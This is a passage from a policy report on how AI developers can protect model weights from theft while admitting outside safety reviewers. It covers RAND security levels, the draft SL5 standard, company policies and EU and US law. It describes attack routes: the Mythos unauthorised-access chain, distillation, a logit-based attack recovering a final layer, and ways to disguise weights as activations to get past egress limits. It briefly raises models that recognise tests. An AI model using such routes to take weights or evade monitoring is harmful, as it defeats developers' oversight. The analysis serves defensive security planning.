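| SL5 | Could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Complete network isolation, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

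To decide which security level each measure belonged in, RAND first had experts score each attack from 1 to 5 on how feasible it would be for one operation in each attacker category against an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND then put measures against that attack in the lowest level whose matching attacker category had a score above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a system can meet the SL3 benchmark without any defence against those eight. RAND then revised the lists of measures over several rounds of expert comments.

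The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about what was possible. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

### Measures that affect a reviewer

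At SL2 a developer tracks every copy of the weights, and at SL3 it keeps them in central, restricted storage. RAND considers this critical because many other controls depend on it. A copy on a reviewer's machine may become the less secure second copy described in the list of attacks. But the levels can apply to that machine too, because a separate organisation running the model is one of the five settings in which RAND says a model needs protection.

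The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the conflict, since most people who use a model don't need to read the weights freely. Most reviewers don't need to either.

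At SL3, authorised users work through software designed to stop them copying the weights. The code that touches the weights offers only simple kinds of access and uses as little outside software as possible. This suits a reviewer who wants to run a standard probe but makes writing new experiments much harder, because every extra function gives an attacker something else to try. SL3 also limits how many queries one account can make and blocks queries that look malicious. A reviewer testing for knowledge of biological weapons sends large numbers of such queries, so the developer would have to make an exception and monitor it closely.

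SL3 also introduces an insider-threat programme. SL4 makes the programme stricter and adds occasional integrity tests of employees. An embedded evaluator would presumably be subject to the same programme.

Confidential computing first appears at SL4. The weights stay encrypted in storage and on the network, and the chip decrypts them only inside protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. Gaps remained in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that vendors exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim for commercial products. The exclusion matters for a copy on a reviewer's premises, where people the developer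 doesn't employ can touch the machine.

SL4 also limits how fast data can leave. For a model of one terabyte and a limit of 10 kilobytes a second:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second = 10⁸ seconds, or about three years

At one megabyte a second, a thief could copy out the weights in 12 days. A limit of ten kilobytes a second allows about 10,000 characters of English text each second, far more than anyone can read, but activations are bulkier. For a layer 10,000 numbers wide, at two bytes per number, the activations for a single word would take two seconds to send. A reviewer under such a limit would have to analyse activations on the developer's machines and take away only summaries. The experts had a heated debate about these limits, and some called them both ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

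### What SL5 would require of visitors, contractors and staff

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, government and data centres. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard of March 2026, version 0.1, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The draft adds SL5 guidance and settings to 43 existing controls in ten families, nearly all from that catalogue, without replacing the original requirements. It covers only what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and the drafters expect to revise it significantly.

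The standard calls for a network with no connection to the outside world, housed in shielded areas called Red Zones. The weights sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves" within that network, each inside a single building. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research that needs the weights all happen inside the enclaves, which run only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature. Interactive coding is forbidden. A reviewer could still submit an experiment, but could not explore the model interactively and choose each step based on the result of the last, as researchers do in much interpretability work.

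Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. People at SenL-5, the custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the developer logs everything they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and the doors work like airlocks to stop a second person from slipping through.

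The standard has no separate rule for outside safety reviewers, so the rule for vendors is the closest fit. Under that rule, reviewers could enter with an escort, but each day of review would take up at least one escort's day. Reviewers could not connect from their own offices unless those offices met the Red Zone requirements.

An embedded evaluator might seek clearance instead. All staff complete a background disclosure modelled on the US government clearance form, and at SenL-4 and SenL-5 they and their references are also interviewed. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From SenL-3 upwards, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on other employment, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that last after they leave. Because an embedded evaluator works for someone else, the developer would probably have to waive or rewrite the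 limits on other employment.

Contractors face similar checks. Outside developers who work on the hardware or critical components get their own sensitivity levels, and a main contractor must pass its security requirements on to its subcontractors.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is enough to stop OC5 attackers, since companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can. They also leave open how low the limit on outgoing data should be.

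### What level have developers reached?

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, gave an outside estimate in May 2025 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She put most frontier developers at around the end of SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4 and some developers much lower. Her estimate is informed, because she works with these companies' security staff. But she did not say which companies were at which level or describe her method, and the estimate is now well over a year old.

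The estimate may have been generous. Thiergart also said in the same talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops. The SL2 benchmark requires weights to be stored on servers, not local devices, so any developer where this happened had not fully met SL2.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, claims only that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states' high-priority operations. This claim about the top level leaves open how close the best developers are to SL4.

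The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and that others have made no public security commitments. Such commitments are statements of intent and can be loosely worded. One developer promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", a qualifier that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises as vague.

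Known breaches provide only indirect evidence. Thiergart cites an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, which many people regard as a leader in security. That shows an insider can take secrets from a well-defended company, but documents are much easier to take than weights because they are far smaller and more people need to read them for their work.

### How much a level promises

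"SL3" can mean either that a system would probably stop an OC3 attack or that the developer has carried out the measures on the SL3 list. A developer could complete the list and still have a weakness it doesn't cover, or skip some measures and protect the weights just as well in another way. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it doesn't certify anyone against them. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this kind of self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

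The word "likely" in the definitions has no number attached, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also criticises. The number would matter a great deal. Suppose that "likely" means a 90% chance of stopping one operation, and that ten operations try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If "likely" means 99%, the chance is about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent: one flaw may let in everyone who finds it. But a valuable model may attract many attempts, and a security level describes the chance of stopping a single attempt.

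The levels cover attempts to copy the weights or to imitate the model through queries, but not ordinary misuse. A developer could reach SL5 and still sell a service that helps its customers plan attacks, so outside reviewers would need to test for that separately. The 2024 scale also doesn't cover sabotage of the model or theft of training methods. RAND (2026) has since extended the framework beyond weights, and the draft SL5 standard covers sabotage, stolen research and stolen outputs, so "SL5" in that standard covers more than it did in 2024. Most of the original analysis also assumes that the hostile state is a foreign one. A developer would have a much harder time protecting its weights if its own government were willing to use state power against companies on its soil.

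The benchmarks will also become outdated, because the experts scored how feasible each attack was in 2024 and AI is making some attacks easier. Thiergart mentions that someone used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, and Nevo expects AI to help attackers with fewer resources in particular. The OC categories are defined by people, time and money, and a crime group with ten people and $1 million can probably do more now than it could in 2024. An unchanged system that met the SL3 benchmark then may no longer stop the attackers that SL3 is supposed to stop.

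## What are developers obliged to do about security and about outside review?

RAND can't require developers to meet its security levels. Developers' duties come from their own safety policies and from a few laws on the largest models. Both describe the duty to protect weights in more detail than the duty to admit reviewers. These duties rarely conflict, mostly because hardly any of the policies or laws give reviewers the right to examine a model's internals. A developer usually breaks no rule by refusing such access on security grounds or by granting it carefully.

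### What companies promise about theft

Anthropic makes the most detailed promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company began applying ASL-3 to its more capable models in May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

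Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It lists "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need that level of security once models can replace the rare experts who could develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. It promises to delay its own work to follow the industry recommendations mainly when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. To explain the policy change, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible" and argued that no company could meet the highest requirements alone.

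Version 3.4 doesn't list the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Anthropic did list them in version 2.2, from May 2025:

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
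| Insiders compromised by a state | No |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No |

RAND's SL3 is supposed to thwart insiders, while ASL-3 excludes insiders with access, so ASL-3 is narrower on the point that matters most for reviewers. Anthropic added this exclusion the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Its first reason was that the danger it had in mind from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Its second was that it thought few employees could steal the weights. The first reason seems weaker, because one thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model.

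In 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls. Its limits on insiders with access included approval by more than one person, temporary permissions and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. These controls make theft harder, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would stop a determined insider. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recommends that developers of models able to automate AI research eventually guard against all insiders, including the chief executive.

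Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's security levels (SL). The September 2025 version recommends about SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for hacking or for weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or dishonest insiders. The framework doesn't separately list the attackers it excludes.

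The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out types of security control, such as layered defences and restricted access, but does not name a RAND level or list the attackers the controls should stop. Models with "High" capability need controls that meet a High standard. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

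OpenAI tightened its practices in 2026 after finding that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI now isolates untrusted code more strictly and inspects activations at every step of a model's output. Staff must pause the activity that set off a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also acknowledged that its framework had to change. Most of these measures are meant to contain the model, though stronger network boundaries should also hinder human thieves. If OpenAI applies the same monitoring to outside reviewers, it could interrupt their tests, because reviewers often provoke bad behaviour on purpose.

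### Does ASL-3 protect against an admitted reviewer?

The answer depends on who counts as an "insider". A public dispute over this in late 2025 concerned cloud providers, but the same question arises for reviewers.

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promises to withstand corporate espionage teams. Anthropic runs Claude in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights, and that protecting a machine against someone with such access is extremely difficult.

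He didn't think an attack was likely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any would consider it worth trying within a year. But Anthropic had promised to be "highly protected" against such teams, and he argued that this promise should cover teams at the companies that host its weights.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, without exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the complaint. Another Anthropic representative said the scenario was outside the policy's scope, and took "insider" to include people at other organisations who have authorised access. Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's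 own staff, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would expect it to cover 50 to 100. The representative doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought that people inside Anthropic outnumbered those who did.

Anthropic's representative also distinguished authorised access to the weights from physical access to the machines. On this reading, a data-centre worker who can touch a server but has no permission to handle the weights would still be an attacker that ASL-3 is supposed to stop. The distinction makes the company's reading more coherent, but it doesn't match the policy's wording. The footnote in version 2.2 refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and many people have access to such systems without permission to use the weights.

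The choice of reading makes a large difference for reviewers. If Anthropic lets a reviewer run fine-tuning experiments on machines that hold the weights, the reviewer is a sophisticated insider on the company's reading, and ASL-3 does not commit Anthropic to stopping them from stealing the model. On Habryka's reading, the reviewer is an outsider, and ASL-3 would cover a reviewer who spied for a competitor. A reviewer who only sends text through the ordinary service is probably not an insider on either reading.

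Anthropic's reading also means that admitting a dishonest reviewer would not in itself breach ASL-3. The company could still have good reasons to refuse such a reviewer, but it couldn't say that ASL-3 required it to.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to document how models would meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment. A reviewer's own machines would presumably have counted as such an environment, so the standard could have applied to the building where a reviewer kept a copy of the weights even if it didn't cover the reviewer as a possible thief. Version 3.4 doesn't repeat this clause, although Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as before.

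### What companies promise reviewers

Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its Risk Reports, which are documents it publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. The company must have at least one outside reviewer examine a report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

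Anthropic may withhold from these reviewers only the parts of the report that it must to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights. A footnote rules out removing material "merely because it is sensitive or to reduce the risk of a leak". Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised the full report to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance, so an outside reviewer may read passages that most employees can't.

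Reviewers in this process judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they may recommend ways to reduce the risks. The process doesn't give them the model's weights or activations. If the report claims that a model doesn't recognise tests, the reviewers can say that the evidence is weak, but the policy gives them no right to check the claim themselves.

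Anthropic can offer more by separate agreement, as it did with METR in October 2026. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR staff had access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, but Anthropic withheld user data, legal material and the architecture. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation of some models when it is "available and feasible", which leaves the decision to OpenAI. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't promise outside testers any particular kind of access.

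### European law

The European Union has the strongest power to demand access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It may appoint independent experts to do this. It can request access through an API (an interface that lets programs query a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission must give reasons for a request and set a deadline, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

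Article 92 doesn't mention weights. "Further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include activations or fine-tuning, but a developer could argue that the Commission can do what it needs without a copy of the weights. Only the Commission and its appointed experts can use the power, not an independent lab or a university.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55). Under Article 78, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. So a developer can't refuse a valid request simply because the weights are valuable, and the Commission shares responsibility for security.

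The EU Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the Act. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The Code also lists measures such as a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored, hardened interfaces and background checks on people who could obtain access. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its ASL-3 security goal leaves out insiders with authorised access, and it's unclear whether that meets the Code's requirement to include insider threats.

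Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluation teams should get access that suits the task, which may include activations, gradients, logits and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For testing after release, the Code mentions several routes, including an API, work on the developer's premises and hardware the developer supplies. The developer can therefore meet the requirement without giving the reviewer a copy of the weights to keep.

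### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires large developers to publish their plans and follow them. A developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The law sets no minimum security level and gives no outsider a right of access, so a developer could describe very limited outside testing and still comply. But a developer that breaks a published promise can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

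It therefore matters which document counts as the published plan. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so violating its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically violate SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, California can't hold Anthropic to all of the promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

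New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach. Developers must publish and follow a plan that covers the security of weights and the use of third parties, and they must report serious incidents. It doesn't entitle reviewers to see a model's internals either.

Illinois' SB 315 differs in requiring outside audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures by reading records and interviewing staff, so a company that must accept an audit isn't necessarily required to allow experiments on the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no current law mandates third-party evaluation or specifies how extensive it should be. That remains broadly true of evaluations that involve work on the model's internals, even with the Commission's power under Article 92.

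### Federal action and export rules

In a June 2026 executive order, the US government called for secure frontier models and early access to them, mainly for itself. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises developers to consider allowing for a government access period of up to 30 days before release. That would help government testers but not independent reviewers.

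Export law could restrict which reviewers a developer may admit. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. General export controls still apply, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export under them. It's less clear when this would cover a foreign reviewer who runs experiments without receiving the weights. Anthropic names export controls among its possible legal reasons for redacting Risk Reports, so these controls could also limit a review of documents.

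### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

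Under the accord, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The outside reviewer must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could do much of this from logs and documents. None of the commitments is specifically about preventing the theft of weights. On cybersecurity, the accord covers monitoring what the models can do and stopping them from hacking other systems.

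The companies can largely decide what access an auditor gets. They haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and have promised only to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord doesn't specify whether auditors may read activations or fine-tune a model, how much time they get, or whether they can publish what they find.

Those details can determine how useful a review is. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before release but received four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. The accord would also allow OpenAI to give its auditor four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and the accord does not change that.

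### When the duties pull apart

The EU Code comes closest to settling what a developer should do when a reviewer asks to fine-tune an unreleased model and read its activations, and the developer's security team objects. It requires the developer to take into account that deeper access for evaluation teams can put the model at risk, and to use appropriate security measures for the evaluation. The natural reading is that the developer should find a secure way to give the access instead of refusing it. But the word "appropriate" gives the developer wide discretion to offer less than the reviewer wants.

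When the Commission makes the request, Article 78 of the AI Act deals with the conflict between security and outside review by requiring the authorities to protect what they receive. Anthropic's policy resolves the conflict for Risk Reports by not accepting the risk of a leak as sufficient reason to withhold a passage from the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't apply this rule to weights. Doing so wouldn't be sensible, because someone with leaked weights and enough chips could run the model.

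SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the developer to follow whatever it has published, and the accord leaves the matter to the companies' future standards. None of these texts specifies which duty should take priority if a test needs a copy of the weights and the reviewer has nowhere secure enough to keep it.

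## How much does admitting reviewers add to the risk of theft?

A developer that turns a reviewer away on security grounds is assuming that the reviewer would make theft noticeably more likely, but nobody has measured the increase. Few outside reviewers have had deep access to closed models, and companies seldom publish details of their security failures. The evidence consists of a survey of expert opinion, calculations of how much data a thief would have to move, and a handful of incidents at contractors and testing organisations.

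A reviewer who only sends queries probably adds little risk of theft, because paying customers can do much the same. A reviewer who holds a copy of the weights could add a lot. Between those extremes, the risk depends mostly on how much data can leave the developer's machines and for how long.

### What the experts thought

The expert opinion comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. The paper covers only closed models, and only reviewers who are companies or independent researchers, not regulators. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, but the recommendations don't obviously favour it, since Hurel and colleagues advise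 developers not to let security concerns get in the way of evaluations that matter for safety.

They sort the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
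- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker gets hold of a reviewer's login.
- Access persistence: access continues after the authorised period and someone exploits it.

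The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes indirectly or to a limited extent. A dash means "not applicable". The matrix has eight rows, although the paper's summary refers to six kinds of access and a later chapter refers to seven.

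| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
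| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative". A "high" rating means that the access would greatly help someone who was already trying to steal the model. Theft may still be unlikely, since very few reviewers may ever try it.

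The matrix rates only one kind of access, "reading internals", as high risk for theft, and that category includes both reading activations and reading the weights. A reviewer who receives probe scores from the developer's server therefore gets the same rating as one who has a full copy of the weights on a disk. The matrix also doesn't distinguish between on-site access, hosted access and a released copy, so it can't show how much a developer would reduce the risk by choosing one over another.

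Some of the matrix's cells are also hard to defend. It gives no rating for lingering access under reading internals, although a reviewer who can still read the weights after the contract ends is plainly a theft risk. It also marks the combination of training data and model theft as not applicable, although an earlier table in the paper links the two. The matrix works as a checklist of things that could go wrong, but small differences between its ratings don't mean much.

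### A dishonest reviewer

Suppose that a developer gives reviewers the same access as its own staff, and that a reviewer is as likely to steal the model as an employee. The risk from insiders then rises in proportion to the number of people admitted:

increase in insider risk = reviewers admitted ÷ people who already have that access

METR had six people working inside Anthropic in October 2026. Disputed estimates of the number of insiders at Anthropic ranged from 50 to 3,000. Adding six people would raise the insider risk by 12% on the lowest estimate and 0.2% on the highest. This calculation is only an illustration, since METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to the weights, but it shows that a developer with thousands of insiders has a weak case for refusing six reviewers because of insider risk.

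The assumption that reviewers and employees are equally likely to steal could be wrong in either direction. Reviewers stay for weeks rather than years, and the developer can watch a few visitors more closely than its whole staff. But the developer didn't hire them and may know little about them, and some also work for its competitors. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. No technical control prevents this, because the reviewer remembers what they learned.

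A dishonest reviewer might also misuse the model without stealing it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses a version without refusal training to get help with a cyberattack. The developer can log and stop this if the model stays on its machines.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers screen reviewers, record their sessions and bind them with contracts. Contracts mainly deter people who have something to lose in court. A spy for a foreign state may have nothing to lose there, so against spies developers have to rely on controls that make the weights difficult for any reviewer to copy.

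### A compromised account or laptop

An honest reviewer can also add to the risk, because someone who steals the reviewer's login gets the same access without having to recruit anyone. The criminal groups and state hackers on RAND's scale may find a small non-profit much easier to break into than a large AI company.

Attackers already use this kind of indirect route elsewhere. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 case involving Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. Attackers stole the digital tokens that Drift signed in with and used them to take large volumes of data from the companies' Salesforce accounts.

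The nearest example at an AI developer is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company gave to a small group of organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026), a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they guessed the model's online location from the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models. They had learned these formats from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had reached Mercor through an open-source tool called LiteLLM, so a weakness in one supplier's software may have helped people misuse another supplier's access.

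Not all of this is confirmed. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one vendor's environment, which doesn't confirm that the access occurred. It said it had so far found no breach beyond that environment. Jungco notes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that it was unclear which vendor was involved, although AI companies commonly use contractors to test models. The contractor may or may not have been doing safety work.

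The reports describe people using Mythos for simple tasks such as building websites, not copying its weights. Anthropic could end that kind of access once it knew about it, but it couldn't have stopped people from using a stolen copy.

### What the results can give away

Some outputs can reveal the width of a model's final layer. The last step of a language model multiplies that layer's activations by a table of weights to produce a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Suppose the layer is 16,384 numbers wide and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each complete list of scores then has 100,000 entries, all calculated from just 16,384 activations. Someone who collects more than 16,384 such lists can work out how many independent numbers determine each list, which is the width of the layer.

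Nicholas Carlini and others turned this type of leak into a practical attack in 2024, and Hurel and colleagues cite their work as the theft of part of a commercial model. In the example above, the last table has 16,384 × 100,000 entries, or about 1.6 billion, which is 0.16% of a model with a trillion parameters. Losing that table matters less than it sounds because nobody can run a model from it alone, though a competitor might want to know the architecture.

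Distillation is the bigger concern, and it needs only a model's ordinary answers. Hurel and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2025 allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used automated queries to imitate its models. OpenAI was alleging abuse of a service open to customers, not a break-in. US agencies accused six China-based AI firms in September 2026 of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

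If competitors can already distill a model from outside, a reviewer with ordinary query access adds little risk. But a reviewer's transcripts may be more useful to a competitor than a customer's, because they can include raw reasoning, log-probabilities and answers from a version of the model without refusals, which developers usually withhold from the public. Hurel and colleagues suggest banning reviewers from collecting outputs for distillation, checking their queries for suspicious patterns and limiting each connection to the test at hand. A complete ban on keeping transcripts would go too far, because reviewers need them to defend findings that a developer disputes.

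### How much data a thief would have to move

An egress limit caps the amount of data that may leave a protected system. To see what it can do, take a hypothetical model with 100 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, whose weights fill one terabyte. If a reviewer records every layer's activations at two bytes per number, each token produces:

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 3,276,800 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes

The activations reach the size of the whole model after:

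10¹² bytes ÷ 3,276,800 bytes per token ≈ 305,000 tokens

That is roughly 230,000 words of English, about the length of two long novels, and a serious review could easily run more text than that through the model. A developer that lets reviewers take away the raw activations for that much text has to allow enough outgoing data for a full copy of the weights.

Reviewers rarely need all of those numbers. A probe usually reads one layer, and often only at the end of a text. If the analysis runs on the developer's machines, the reviewer may need only a score and a few statistics for each test:

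| What leaves the system | Volume | Share of a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers for 305,000 tokens | 1 terabyte | 100% |
| Activations from one layer for 305,000 tokens | 10 gigabytes | 1% |
| Activations from one layer for the last token of 10,000 texts | 328 megabytes | 0.03% |
| 10,000 results of one kilobyte each | 10 megabytes | 0.001% |

A reviewer can't have smuggled out more data than left the system. If only 10 megabytes left, the reviewer took at most 10 megabytes of weights, however they were disguised. The developer can rely on this even if it doesn't trust the reviewer or understand the reviewer's code, provided that all outgoing data is counted.

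But the developer can't tell from the volume alone what the reviewer took. A terabyte of outgoing data may be exactly the activations the reviewer asked for, or it may be the weights, scrambled to look like activations, since both are long lists of numbers. The developer could check by rerunning the same texts and comparing the results, but this means repeating the computation, and small rounding differences between runs would leave some room to hide data.

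The limit on how much data reviewers can copy out has to be lower than the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. Developers can compress weights to about half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality, which shrinks a trillion-parameter model from a terabyte to 500 gigabytes. The limit must also cover all reviewers together, because five reviewers allowed 100 gigabytes each could take the whole compressed model between them.

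An egress limit protects smaller secrets much less. Ten megabytes holds about 10 million characters of English, or several thousand pages, which is more than enough for a list of passwords or a description of how the developer trained the model. The limit also doesn't reliably prevent distillation, which requires useful answers from the model rather than its weights.

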